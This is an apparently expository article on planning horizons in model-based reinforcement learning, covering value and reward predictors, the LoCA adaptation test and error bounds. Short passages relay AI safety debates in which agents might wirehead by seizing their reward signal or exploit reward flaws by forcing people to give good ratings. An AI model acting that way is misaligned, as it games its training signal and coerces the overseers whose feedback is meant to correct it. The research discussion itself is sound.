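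Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, worked out when such a planner should look further ahead. They start with the case where the planner knows the rewards exactly and every habitual value has the same variance, σ². The value of a two-step plan then has variance γ⁴σ², and that of a three-step plan has variance γ⁶σ². Each extra step removes about 10% of the remaining variance at γ = 0.95, the value in their simulations, but would remove only 0.6% at γ = 0.997. Deeper search could still help at the higher γ if value estimates become more accurate closer to the goal, as Sezener and colleagues note they often do in chess.

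Reducing uncertainty is only useful if it might change the choice. Their algorithm therefore estimates how much reward the agent could expect to gain by extending each plan by one step:

gain = E[max(μ*, best score among the other plans)] − best score now

Here μ* is the plan's score after the extra step. Its value is unknown before that step is computed, so the agent treats it as a random number centred on the current score, with a variance of (1 − γ²) times the plan's present variance. The agent extends the plan with the largest expected gain, as long as that gain exceeds the penalty for the time it takes. Otherwise it stops searching and acts.

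Suppose γ = 0.9, the best plan scores 10, and an alternative scores 9 with a standard deviation of 5. The expected gain from extending the alternative by one step is about 0.46. If the alternative scored 4 with the same uncertainty, the expected gain would be about 0.002, because one more step would rarely raise its score above 10. If a step must gain more than 0.1 to be worthwhile, the agent should extend the alternative only in the first case.

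Sezener and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulated 7 × 7 grid with the goal in one corner. An inexperienced agent searched almost equally in all directions. After learning from ten sample trajectories per state, it searched mostly towards the goal. In simulation, the algorithm also reproduced the gradual shift from planning to habit seen in trained animals. As the agent grows more certain of its stored values, further search becomes less likely to change its choice. The formal model assumes that actions have predictable results and that the agent knows the rewards, so it doesn't cover cases where searching further introduces errors from a learned model.

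### Imagined rewards and cached values

A similar idea came up in the comments under AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's post *My AGI Threat Model* (March 2021), where Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, brought up the example of the slide. In *A case for AGI safety research far in advance* (2021), Byrnes described the post as arguing that misaligned artificial general intelligence, a very capable system with goals its designers didn't intend, is an existential risk.

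Byrnes answered that the right relation between value and reward depends on how the agent plans. If the planner imagines arbitrarily far ahead and the value function judges the whole imagined future, he thought the value function should become practically a copy of the reward function. If the agent imagines nothing and the value function judges the present state or action, it should predict the reward to come. He saw a continuum between these extremes and thought that the brain does both. Someone might put on their shoes because they picture themselves eating candy from the shop ten minutes later. After many trips, putting on shoes may feel worthwhile without picturing the candy, because the brain has cached the value of that action.

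Demski disagreed that a value function can be more or less like a reward function. Given the same imagined trip to the shop for candy, the two produce different outputs. The reward function gives a number for each moment, with a high one for eating the candy. The value function gives one number for the whole plan, including the sugar crash that comes after the imagined part ends. The Bellman equation determines whether that number is correct.

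Byrnes soon agreed that he should have compared the value of a complete imagined future with the sum of its rewards. His continuum still describes how far ahead the agent imagines. If the agent imagines as far as the candy, it puts on the shoes because of the predicted reward, but if it stops at the front door, it has to rely on the value estimate. A longer horizon changes how much the agent relies on V̂, but not what V̂ should be. Byrnes's later definition of *inner alignment*, in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, fits Demski's standard. It requires the value the agent assigns to an imagined plan to accurately reflect the rewards that the plan would trigger.

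Demski pointed out that if an agent could imagine the whole future and compute its rewards, it wouldn't need a separate value function. Byrnes replied that the agent has to predict rewards as well, and some depend on things that are hard to predict, such as whether a person will be pleased with the result.

In a later post he gave a reason for keeping both predictors. If the value drops sharply during an imagined sequence, the drop may be a mistake or the agent may have just collected a reward. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the value falls from 10 to 7 in one step. These values are consistent with a predicted reward of 10 − 0.9 × 7 = 3.7 for that step. If the agent predicts a reward of 0, at least one of the predictions is wrong. The agent can notice the inconsistency without acting and change one prediction to match the other, but it needs real rewards to find out which was wrong.

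### LeCun's fixed cost and trainable critic

Demski would have preferred to give the agent direct access to the reward function because he thought learning it was likely to cause problems, though he thought the same of writing it by hand. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a partly handwritten design in 2022. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a fixed *intrinsic cost* that measures the agent's immediate discomfort and a trainable critic that predicts future values of that cost. LeCun (2022) calls this critic equivalent to a critic in reinforcement learning. A cost is a negative reward, so the fixed module replaces the reward predictor, and the critic provides the value estimate. How to train the critic was still an open question.

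In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argues that the critic may misjudge plans unlike anything in its past experience. A planner that searches widely for low-cost plans would tend to find ones that the critic wrongly rates as good. With a short horizon, these mistakes could determine the agent's behaviour even if the intrinsic cost were perfect.

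### Whether such planners aim at reward

Byrnes has also argued that a planner of this kind generally has a goal, but that the goal is usually not to maximise the reward signal. In his account, one part of the agent makes plans according to how desirable the agent finds the outcomes it imagines. Another part compares those judgements with the rewards that arrive, and adjusts the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. The agent might come to want food, company or praise because thoughts of them came before a reward. It might also come to want the reward signal itself and try to take control of it, which researchers call *wireheading*, but the design doesn't guarantee this.

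*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* quotes a related claim by Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, that agents trained with deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and above all else. In his view, rewards shape the network during training and do not express how good an outcome is.

The essayist Gwern rejected this for agents that search. Arguing with Turner about AlphaZero, he pointed out that a large enough tree search eventually covers the whole game, so the true results replace the network's estimates and remove any errors in them. He regarded the network as a cache that saves the search some computation. As evidence, he noted that Go programs give up territory when they are ahead to make a win more certain. Their reward depends only on winning, so they give up the usual signs of success, such as territory,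 when these no longer help them win.

Turner replied that he would call a system reward-driven if most of its optimisation came from searching directly on reward. He didn't think AlphaZero met this condition, because it was already very strong without the search.

Gwern's argument applies as H grows without bound and the value term vanishes. Real searches stop long before that, and in chess the value estimates usually determine the move. The argument also requires the true rules, which AlphaZero has. With a learned model, an unlimited search would find the plan with the highest predicted reward, but that reward might be high because of a prediction error.

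Turner's comparison doesn't show which predictor decides the choice either, because removing the search doesn't separate the two. TD-MPC2 also did worse without its planner, but that planner relies heavily on value estimates. To separate the predictors, researchers would have to remove Δrewards and ΔV in turn and see whether the agent chooses differently.

Even that test wouldn't show what the agent is aiming at. Gwern also argued that the value estimates come from rewards and that training eventually corrects them. If they were exact, an agent with a short horizon would choose just as well as one that adds up every future reward. Gwern and Turner expect different behaviour mainly where the estimates are wrong, for example if the network has learned to value capturing pieces in positions where that loses the game. Gwern expects more search and training to remove such errors, while Turner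 thinks the agent may keep pursuing whatever correlated with reward in the past.

Byrnes has since put more weight on the opposite danger. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he argues that continued learning tends to fit an agent's motivations to the reward function too closely, so the agent exploits the function's flaws. For example, if human feedback were part of the reward, such an agent might force people to give it good ratings.

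## What happens when rewards change after training

Experimenters can test how much an agent depends on its value estimates by changing the rewards after training, which makes those estimates wrong. A changed reward within the planning horizon affects the agent's next choice immediately, provided the agent predicts that reward correctly. If the changed reward lies beyond the horizon, the agent keeps acting on the old reward until it relearns the value estimate.

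At the fork from the first section, suppose the last reward on the right path falls from 4 to 1. The right path is now worth 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729, so the agent should go left for the immediate reward of 1. Suppose also that the agent discovers the change by repeating only the last step of the right path. This corrects the predicted reward for that step and the value of the fourth state, where the step begins. The second and third states keep their old values of 3.24 and 3.6.

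| H | Right path's score | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.916 | Right |
| 2 | 0.81 × 3.6 = 2.916 | Right |
| 3 | 0.729 × 1 = 0.729 | Left |
| 4 | 0.729 + 0 = 0.729 | Left |

The agent doesn't have to walk the whole path again to correct the old values. If it has stored the step from the third state to the fourth, it can compute a new target of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the third state, and then 0.81 for the second. An agent with a short horizon can therefore adapt quickly if it retrains its values for the affected states. A long horizon doesn't guarantee that the agent adapts, because an agent that still predicts a reward of 4 for the last step goes right even at H = 4.

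### The LoCA test

*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test, which applies this idea to whole learning agents. The test follows the design of experiments that neuroscientists use to detect planning in people and animals.

The environment has two terminal states, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. In task A, reaching T1 gives a reward of 4 and reaching T2 gives 2. In task B, T1 gives only 1 and T2 still gives 2. All other rewards are 0. With γ = 0.97, T1 is the better destination in task A unless it is at least 23 steps farther away than T2. In task B, T2 is better unless it is at least 23 steps farther away than T1. Changing the reward at T1 therefore switches the better destination from almost every starting state.

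The test has three phases:

1. The agent trains on task A until its predictions settle.
2. The task switches to B, but every episode starts in a small zone around T1 that the agent can't leave. It experiences the new reward and nothing else.
3. The agent trains on task B from starting points across the whole environment.

During the third phase, the researchers regularly pause training and start the agent about halfway between T1 and T2. An agent that has made full use of the second phase heads for T2 from the first check. The *LoCA regret* measures how far an agent falls short of this:

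regret = Σ (1 − f_i) × Δ

Here f_i is the fraction of episodes at check i in which the agent reaches T2 in time, and Δ is the number of training steps between checks. An agent that always misses T2 for the first 2,000 steps and always reaches it afterwards has a regret of 2,000, shown as 2 in the tables below, where regret is in thousands of steps.

Van Seijen and colleagues first tried the test on a 25 × 4 grid with agents that store their predictions in tables. Two of the agents, Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning, learn action values from real experience without a model.

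| Agent | Regret when learning task B from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model with value iteration | 7.29 | 0 |
| The same, with irrelevant information added to the state | 32.98 | 0 |
| Learned model, updating only the current state's value | 10.25 | 1.72 |
| Sarsa(λ) | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Q-learning | 68.25 | 39.52 |

*Value iteration* applies the Bellman equation to every state repeatedly until the values stop changing. The new reward at T1 therefore changes the values on the far side of the grid before the agent returns there.

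Irrelevant information slowed the planning agent in the second row so much that it learned task B from scratch at about the same speed as Sarsa(λ), which doesn't plan. The researchers wanted a new test because learning speed on a single task would not have distinguished the two agents. The LoCA regret is 0 for the planning agent and 14.92 for Sarsa(λ).

### MuZero on Mountain Car

Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. T1 was at the top of the hill, and the car reached T2 by coming almost to rest at the bottom. With its best setting, MuZero had a LoCA regret of 2.24, compared with 7.30 for Sarsa(λ). MuZero's regret was clearly above the ideal of 0, even though the task is simple. These numbers are not on the same scale as those from the grid.

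The result depended heavily on how much random noise MuZero added to its policy network's probabilities for the first action. A noise weight of 0.2 worked best. A weight of 0.1 raised the regret to 5.93 and 0.4 raised it to 4.35, while at 0.6 or more the agent no longer learned the right policy. Running 100 simulations per move instead of 50 made no substantial difference.

The distance to the terminal states may explain this result. The car needs about 80 to 120 steps to reach either one from the middle. A search with 50 simulations can't look that far ahead, and one with 100 would have to use nearly all of them on a single line of play. The changed reward was therefore almost always beyond the search horizon, so the agent's choice of action depended on the value estimate. This explanation is an inference, since van Seijen and colleagues didn't report search depths and called for more experiments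 to find the cause.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, point to how MuZero trains its value estimate. Each value target ends in a search value that MuZero saved when it played the game. In the second phase it plays only near T1, so its saved search values for the rest of the environment still reflect task A, and training on them preserves the old value estimates. Running fresh searches on old games, as EfficientZero does, would recompute these targets, but neither study tested it.

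### Models that assume the old policy

In another grid experiment, van Seijen and colleagues varied how many steps the model predicts at once.

| Model | Regret when learning task B from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 42.98 | 1.68 |
| 2 steps | 40.25 | 24.87 |
| 5 steps | 34.51 | 34.77 |

The last column shows results for a 5-step model, which differs from a planner with H = 5. The planner chains five one-step predictions and can consider any action at each step. The 5-step model receives only the first action. It predicts where the agent will be five steps later, and the rewards along the way, assuming that the agent then behaves as it usually does. After training on task A, the agent usually walks towards T1, so the model can't predict what would happen if the agent turned round after the first action. The last column is therefore not evidence that a longer planning horizon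 slows adaptation.

Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that a similar dependence on the old policy could explain MuZero's result. MuZero's model predicts one step at a time for any action, so the dependence would have to come from elsewhere. It could come from the value estimate, or from the policy network, which steers the search towards familiar actions. The benefit of moderate noise is consistent with it coming from the policy network.

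### What counts as passing

Wan and colleagues criticise the regret score because agents experience the whole environment in the third phase. Any learning method can improve with that experience, whether or not it plans. A regret of 0 shows that the agent adapted in the second phase, but the size of a regret above 0 is a poor measure of how well the agent plans.

MuZero's lead over Sarsa(λ) is hard to interpret for this reason. MuZero learned task B more slowly than Sarsa(λ) from scratch, with a regret of 15.21 against 12.55, so it must have carried over something useful from the first two phases. That could be a partly successful plan or a better internal description of the car's position and speed.

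In their version of the test, Wan and colleagues measure the agent's return during the second phase, starting it from places across the environment. They call an agent adaptive if it comes close to the best possible return in both of the first two phases. If an agent never masters task A, they don't classify it as adaptive or non-adaptive.

Three agents had performed almost equally well on task A in the grid, but only one adapted when the rewards changed. Each agent used a learned model to update the value of one state per step. The agent that adapted had a one-step model and updated randomly chosen states. The second agent had the same model but updated only its current state, and the third updated randomly chosen states with a two-step model.

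The two agents that failed mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing, so they earned less than Sarsa(λ), which kept going to T1 and collecting its reduced reward of 1. The agent that updated only its current state probably got stuck at the boundary of the zone around T1, where corrected values met old ones. Suppose the last state outside the zone has an old value of 3.60, the state behind it has an old value of 3.49, and the first state inside has a corrected value of 0.93. With γ = 0.97, entering the zone scores 0.90 and stepping back scores 3.39, so the agent steps back. From there, stepping forward scores 3.49, more than retreating further, so the agent steps forward again and the cycle repeats.

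### A planner that failed without a value estimate

Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet (Dreamer's predecessor) and DreamerV2, and neither adapted to the change in rewards. The agents controlled a simulated arm with two joints, which they observed as 64 × 64 pixel images. T1 and T2 were targets in opposite corners. Reaching one didn't end the episode, so the arm could stay there and collect the reward at every step.

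PlaNet samples action sequences much as TD-MPC2 does, but it scores them by their predicted rewards alone, without a value estimate. Wan and colleagues gave it a horizon of 50 steps, and the arm needs only about 25 actions on average to reach a target, so PlaNet's plans were usually long enough to include the changed reward. Since PlaNet also had no old value estimates to distort its scores, its failure must have come from the predictions inside the horizon.

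The researchers mapped the rewards that each agent predicted across the task and found two errors. When the agents kept all their stored experience, they still trained on old visits to T1 that gave a reward of 4, so their predicted reward there stayed too high. When the researchers cleared the stored experience at each phase change, both agents learned the new reward at T1 but lost their predictions for everywhere else. A neural network that trains only on data from one region can overwrite what it learned about others, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*.

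The first error comes from averaging rewards across tasks. If a fraction p of the stored visits to T1 come from task A, a reward predictor that learns the average outputs 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p. T2 gives a reward of 2, so T1 looks better until p falls below one third. DreamerV2 made this error and stayed with the worse target even after much longer training in the third phase.

Wan and colleagues list four failure modes in all:

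| Cause | Prediction that goes wrong | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| The agent updates values only for states it visits | Value estimate | One grid agent and, in part, MuZero |
| The model assumes the old policy | Learned model and its rewards | The grid agent with a two-step model |
| Old experience outweighs the new | Reward predictor | PlaNet and DreamerV2 with all their stored experience |
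| The network forgets places missing from its recent data | Reward predictor | PlaNet and DreamerV2 with an emptied store |

Only the first cause is in how the agent updates its values, so failing a LoCA test doesn't prove that an agent was relying on its value estimate. In DreamerV2, a wrong reward prediction at T1 also makes the value estimates wrong, because the critic learns from predicted rewards.

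One agent with approximate predictions did pass. It used linear functions instead of neural networks, with inputs chosen so that learning about one state hardly affected predictions for distant ones. It also updated values at stored states from across the environment. On Mountain Car, it came close to the best return in the second phase, even when random actions replaced half of its choices. A neural-network version of the same method failed, and when the second phase ran longer, its reward predictor eventually forgot T2 altogether.

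### Forgetting only what is out of date

Agents normally delete the oldest experience in their replay buffer first. A large buffer then keeps old rewards from T1 for too long, while a small one soon loses everything about T2. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) changes which samples the agent deletes. When a new sample arrives and the buffer holds too many from nearby states, the agent deletes the oldest of those. New samples from T1 then replace old ones, and samples from T2 stay because the agent collects no new ones there.

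The agent needs a measure of which states are near each other. It collects experience by taking random actions at the start of training, then trains a network to place states that are one action apart close together and other states farther apart. The measure stays fixed after that.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues first applied the rule to the neural-network agent that had failed on Mountain Car. With the rule, the agent adapted while storing about 30,000 samples instead of 4.5 million. It also adapted on a small grid that it observed as images. Two agents with very large ordinary stores adapted on this grid for a while, because new rewards from T1 outnumbered old ones in their stores, which still held enough experience of the rest of the grid. As that experience became rarer, their performance fell again.

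PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences of steps, so deleting single samples would leave gaps. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues kept the sequences but erased outdated rewards from them, and the agents skipped those steps when training the reward predictor. Both agents then came close to the best return in the arm task. With a large ordinary store, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1, the average of an even mix of 4s and 1s. With a small ordinary store, it predicted about 1 but forgot T2. With local forgetting, it predicted about 1 and still remembered T2.

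This is strong evidence that the reward predictor was the main obstacle in the arm task, because both agents adapted when only their training data changed. DreamerV2's success also shows that an agent can correct the values of distant states without revisiting them after the change. Its critic learns from imagined trajectories that start at stored states, so it can relearn those values once the predicted reward at T1 is right.

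The test was favourable in other respects, since random actions were enough to explore the environment, only the reward changed, and both targets were close. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues warn that longer distances would also make planning harder, and that DreamerV2 might then need further changes.

### Separate predictors for separate places

Local forgetting corrects the data, but a single network still has to relearn one reward without disturbing its other predictions. In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) instead give the network a separate reward output for each group of states and share the rest of the network. The agent groups states by the rewards it finds there during early exploration. In these tasks it consistently found three groups, one for T1, one for T2 and one for everywhere else.

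A separate classifier detects rewards that don't fit what the agent has experienced. When one appears at T1, the agent discards its old data for that group, freezes the rest of the model and retrains only the output for T1. It continues to update its values with predictions from all three groups, so the new reward can affect values in the rest of the environment.

Agents with partial models adapted much faster than agents with local forgetting, both on the simpler tasks and in the PlaNet and Dreamer versions. The partial-model agents needed about as much memory and time as the ordinary agents, while an earlier design with three complete models needed three times as much. The ranking of the agents stayed similar when Alver and colleagues made the test harder by adding noise to the rewards and, in one version, making the zone around T1 slippery in the second phase.

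The method suits this test unusually well, though, because T1, T2 and the rest of the environment have clearly different rewards, and the change affects exactly one group. A walking robot's reward varies continuously with its speed and posture, so it's less obvious how an agent should divide the task or which part to retrain. Alver and colleagues note that they assume good early exploration and a useful measure of similarity between states.

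### Newer agents

A search found no later LoCA results for DreamerV3 or TD-MPC2. Alver and colleagues cite DreamerV3 but took their Dreamer baselines and settings from the 2023 study, which used DreamerV2.

TD-MPC2 trains both its reward and value predictors on stored rewards, so old rewards from T1 could corrupt both directly. They could also affect DreamerV3's critic through its second loss. Erasing outdated rewards from only the reward predictor's training data might therefore not be enough for either agent. Because TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead, nearly all of its adaptation would also depend on changes in its value estimates.

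The closest recent experiments change how the environment behaves. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) measures a trained DreamerV3 agent's prediction errors when parts of a simulation suddenly change. In a task where a robot arm carries a ball, a local change more than doubled the error in predicted observations and sharply raised the error in predicted rewards. The agent had finished training, so the experiment shows how a change disrupts the predictions but not how quickly an agent can correct them.

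*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) measures how long an agent takes to recover after its environment changes. An agent that had learned to drive in simulation needed about 40,000 further steps to adapt to a real model car, and about 10,000 to adapt to a single change in how the real car handled. The paper leaves changes in the reward function to future work.

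### Planning and habit in people

People who plan a few steps and then rely on habitual values should also be slow to respond to distant changes. In their three-step task, Keramati and colleagues found that participants planned fewer steps ahead as time pressure increased, which suggests that people give up some accuracy for speed. The same person could then respond to a distant change when there is time to think but miss it when rushed, even with the same knowledge of the rewards.

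People also seem to limit their planning in other settings. *Approximate planning in spatial search* (2024) reviews evidence from several tasks, including the Tower of London, a puzzle in which players stack disks in a given order using as few moves as possible. Players deviate more from the shortest solution when the puzzle requires them to look further ahead.

Experience seems to affect planning depth differently across tasks. Sezener and colleagues' model predicts shallower search as stored values become more reliable, but *Approximate planning in spatial search* cites studies of chess and the game Four in a Row in which more expert players searched deeper. Positions rarely repeat in board games, so a player's stored values may stay uncertain for longer than in a small task with a few familiar states. Experts may also simulate each move with less effort, which would make deeper search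 worthwhile even if their stored values had improved.

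## How errors in rewards, model and values reach the decision

In the arm task, a single wrong reward made two agents choose the worse target. Most agents have smaller errors in all their predictions, and each kind of error affects the planning sum differently. A longer horizon reduces the effect of some errors and increases that of others.

### Errors in a single score

Suppose the reward predictor is never wrong by more than ε_r. In the worst case, every imagined step has an error of this size in the same direction, and the score is wrong by

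ε_r (1 + γ + … + γ^(H−1)) = ε_r (1 − γ^H) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and ε_r = 0.01, this is about 0.03 at H = 3 and 0.4 at H = 50. It stays below 1 at any finite horizon.

If the value estimate at the last imagined state is wrong by ε_v, the score is wrong by γ^H ε_v. At γ = 0.99, a short horizon reduces this error only slightly, and 90% of it remains after ten steps.

An error in the learned model affects both parts of the score, because both predictors receive the wrong state. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots, 2020) describes robots that plan how to push objects using a simple model in which nothing rolls or slides away. Suppose such a model predicts that a ball will stop beside the target, when it will roll off the table. Even if the reward predictor and the value estimate are both right about a ball beside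 the target, the score is wrong.

The *total variation distance* measures this kind of error. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real environment give to any set of next states. If the distance is at most ε_m for one step, it is at most tε_m after t steps. When rewards lie between 0 and R_max and value estimates between 0 and V_max, the model can therefore change the score by at most

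C = R_max Σ γ^t t ε_m + γ^H H ε_m V_max  (t = 0 to H − 1)

With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, V_max = 100, ε_m = 0.001 and H = 10, the rewards contribute 0.04 to C and the value at the last state contributes 0.90. Most of the possible damage from a bad model here comes through the value term, even if the value estimate is perfect.

### From one score to the long run

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, worked out how much return an agent can miss because of these errors. Their agent, LOOP, learns values with a model-free algorithm and plans with them when it acts. The bound is

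J* − J_H ≤ 2 / (1 − γ^H) × [C + ε_p/2 + γ^H ε_v]

- J* is the expected return of the best possible policy, and J_H is the planning agent's.
- ε_v is the largest difference, at any state, between the value estimate and the value under the best policy.
- ε_p is the cost of imperfect search, meaning how far the plan that the agent finds can fall short of the best plan available to it.
- C is the effect of model error defined above.

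The bound comes from comparing two plans. If the better plan's score is too low by C + γ^H ε_v and the worse plan's score is too high by the same amount, the agent can choose the worse plan and lose up to 2(C + γ^H ε_v) + ε_p, where ε_p accounts for imperfect search. After carrying out the plan's H actions, the agent plans again and can lose as much again, discounted by γ^H. Adding up 1 + γ^H + γ^(2H) + … gives the factor 1 / (1 − γ^H).

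Sikchi and colleagues assume that the agent knows the reward function, so their bound has no term for reward errors. Adding the worst case for reward errors from above to the bracket increases the bound by 2ε_r / (1 − γ), which does not depend on the horizon.

It also cancels out of the model term if V_max = R_max / (1 − γ), the value of receiving the largest reward forever. The sum in C is

Σ γ^t t = γ(1 − γ^H) / (1 − γ)² − Hγ^H / (1 − γ)

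The second part cancels against the value part of C, which leaves

C = γ(1 − γ^H) ε_m R_max / (1 − γ)²

Multiplying by 2 / (1 − γ^H) gives a model term of 2γ ε_m R_max / (1 − γ)², which does not depend on H. An agent that carries out its plans in full relies on the model for every step, whether those plans are long or short.

With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, ε_m = 0.001, ε_v = 1 and perfect search, the bound gives:

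| H | Model term | Value term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8 | 198 | 217.8 |
| 10 | 19.8 | 18.9 | 38.7 |
| 50 | 19.8 | 3.1 | 22.9 |

The largest possible return in this example is 100, so the bound is uninformative at H = 1. At longer horizons the value term keeps falling while the model term stays the same, so this bound alone gives no best intermediate horizon.

### Replanning after every action

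The proof assumes that the agent carries out all H actions before it plans again. TD-MPC2 plans again after every action, and so does LOOP in practice. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of TD-MPC2, applies a version of the bound to such planners anyway, but the difference between replanning after every action and carrying out all H can be large.

Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.9 and action B gives none. The value estimate is 0.5 too high in states where the agent took B ten steps earlier, and 0.5 too low where it took A. With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, starting a plan with B instead of A loses 0.9 in reward but raises the discounted final value estimate by 0.904, so the highest-scoring plan is B followed by nine A's. An agent that carries out the whole plan before replanning takes B once every ten steps and loses about 9.4 in discounted return. An agent that replans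 after every action takes B every time and loses 90.

Replanning causes this problem only because the end of the plan keeps moving. In *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies*, Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor (2019) analyse an agent that stores values only for every h-th time step of an episode. It replans after each action, but always up to the next such step, so it uses a stored value only once per h steps. For an episode of T steps with rewards of at most 1, they prove that in the long run model error lowers the expected reward per episode by at most T(T − 1)ε_P, and errors in the value updates lower it by at most 2Tε_V / h. ε_P bounds the sum of the absolute differences in next-state probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance.

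With T = 100, ε_P = 0.002 and ε_V = 1, the model term is 19.8 at every h. The value term is 200 at h = 1, 20 at h = 10 and 4 at h = 50. These numbers are close to those in the table, although the tasks differ and the agent replans.

For a planner with a moving endpoint, like TD-MPC2, the argument behind the bound of Sikchi and colleagues still works if the agent can make a new mistake at every step. The factor 2 / (1 − γ^H) then becomes 2 / (1 − γ). With the same values as before and perfect search, the bracket is

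C + γ^H ε_v = (1 − γ^H) × 9.9 + γ^H × 1

This bound is a weighted average of 9.9 for the model and 1 for the value estimate. A longer horizon shifts weight towards the model, so the possible error in a score rises from 1.09 at H = 1 to 4.5 at H = 50. If ε_v were above 9.9, a longer horizon would reduce the possible error instead. The best horizon under this bound is therefore either the shortest or the longest possible.

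With these numbers, the replanning bound is above 100 at every horizon, so it is not a useful estimate of an agent's actual loss. It also does not account for an important benefit of replanning, that each new plan starts from the state the agent actually reached.

### What can make an intermediate horizon best

These calculations hold fixed several things that can change with the horizon, including the difficulty of the search. A plan for a robot with 20 controls contains 60 numbers at H = 3 and 1,000 at H = 50, so a planner with a fixed number of samples will probably search the longer plans less thoroughly. In the bound for whole plans, search adds ε_p / (1 − γ^H). At γ = 0.99, this term is larger at H = 50 than at H = 10 only if ε_p is more than about four times as large. In a task where a planner had the exact dynamics, it did better with 32 steps than with 64, which Bhardwaj and colleagues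 attribute to the difficulty of searching longer plans.

Model error can also grow as imagined states move away from the training data. Sikchi and colleagues give a second version of their bound that uses the model's average error on stored data and adds terms for how far the planner departs from those data. In the table above, the value term falls by 15.9 between H = 10 and H = 50. If ε_m rose from 0.001 at H = 10 to more than about 0.0018 at H = 50, the model term would grow by more than 15.9, and H = 10 would give the better bound.

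The simplification also depends on a very high ceiling for the value estimate. In a task with rare rewards, an agent might know that no state is worth more than 10, even though a single step can pay 1. Setting V_max = 10 and keeping everything else the same changes the results for whole plans:

| H | Model term | Value term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 18.9 | 21.7 |
| 50 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 9.1 |
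| 100 | 9.4 | 1.2 | 10.6 |

The bound now has a minimum near H = 50. The low ceiling limits the harm from a wrong final state, but the calculation still allows every imagined reward to be wrong by up to 1, and longer plans contain more of these rewards.

Compared with acting without a model, planning reduces the influence of value errors but introduces model errors, a trade-off that Sikchi and colleagues emphasise. Suppose an agent chooses actions directly from action-value estimates with errors of up to 1. The bound on its lost return has no model term, but it is 2 / (1 − γ) = 200 points, again more than the agent could lose in this example. Under the whole-plan bound, planning ten steps ahead has the better guarantee as long as ε_m is below about 0.009.

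They also tested it with agents that learned from fixed datasets, by adding planning to the values that existing algorithms had learned. Planning raised scores by an average of 16% over one algorithm and 29% over another, but the gains varied widely. With the second algorithm and data from a moderately good policy, planning raised the score from 32.1 to 56.5 for a simulated hopping robot but only from 39.3 to 39.5 for a running one. The results support planning with learned values, but they don't show which errors planning corrected.

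### A bound that grows with the horizon

The analysis by Bhardwaj and colleagues does give a model term that grows with H. They use one number, α, to limit both the error in each reward and the sum of the absolute differences in next-state probabilities. Writing ΔR and ΔV for the ranges of possible rewards and values, and ε for the value error, the bound is

2 × [γ(1 − γ^(H−1)) / ((1 − γ^H)(1 − γ)) × αH × ΔR/2 + γ^H αH / (1 − γ^H) × ΔV/2 + α / (1 − γ) + γ^H ε / (1 − γ^H)]

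The first two terms cover errors in predicted states. The third covers reward errors and doesn't depend on H, which agrees with the result above. The last matches the value term in the whole-plan bound.

With α = 0.002, ΔR = 1, ΔV = 100 and γ = 0.99, the two state-error terms together contribute 19.8 at H = 1, 20.7 at H = 10, 25.1 at H = 50 and 31.2 at H = 100. If ε = 1, the full bound is lowest at a horizon of about 42.

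This optimum results from a loose approximation. The formula multiplies every imagined reward after the first by αH, as if the model were as inaccurate after one step as after H steps. Sikchi and colleagues let the error build up one step at a time. With these ranges, the growth then disappears, so their calculation gives no reason to expect a best horizon near 42.

Because an agent usually doesn't know how large its errors are, Bhardwaj and colleagues average over fallback points, much as Dreamer does, instead of choosing H from the formula. They also rely less on the model as the value estimate improves.

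### Errors that move together

The bounds add up the largest possible error of each kind. Errors in a real agent are often related, which can make the result better or worse.

Dreamer's critic inherits errors from the predicted rewards it learns from. If every predicted reward is 0.01 too high and γ = 0.99, the critic's value estimates settle 1 too high. With a horizon of H = 10, the reward errors add 0.096 to the score and the error in the final value adds 0.904. At H = 50, they add 0.395 and 0.605. The total error is 1 in both cases, so changing the horizon only moves the error between the two terms, and comparing scores at different horizons does not reveal it.

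An error that raises the scores of all plans of equal length by the same amount doesn't affect the choice between them. However, an error of 1 in a single state can change the decision if two plans have similar scores.

A model error can bias the reward sum and the final value in the same direction. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot will stay on its feet, the predicted rewards will include points for standing, and the final value will add points for standing later. The agent can also count a reward twice. Suppose a plan earns 10 points by passing through a door, but the model's last state is so vague that the value network estimates its value as if the door were still ahead. The plan's score then includes 10 points in the reward sum and nearly 10 more in the final value.

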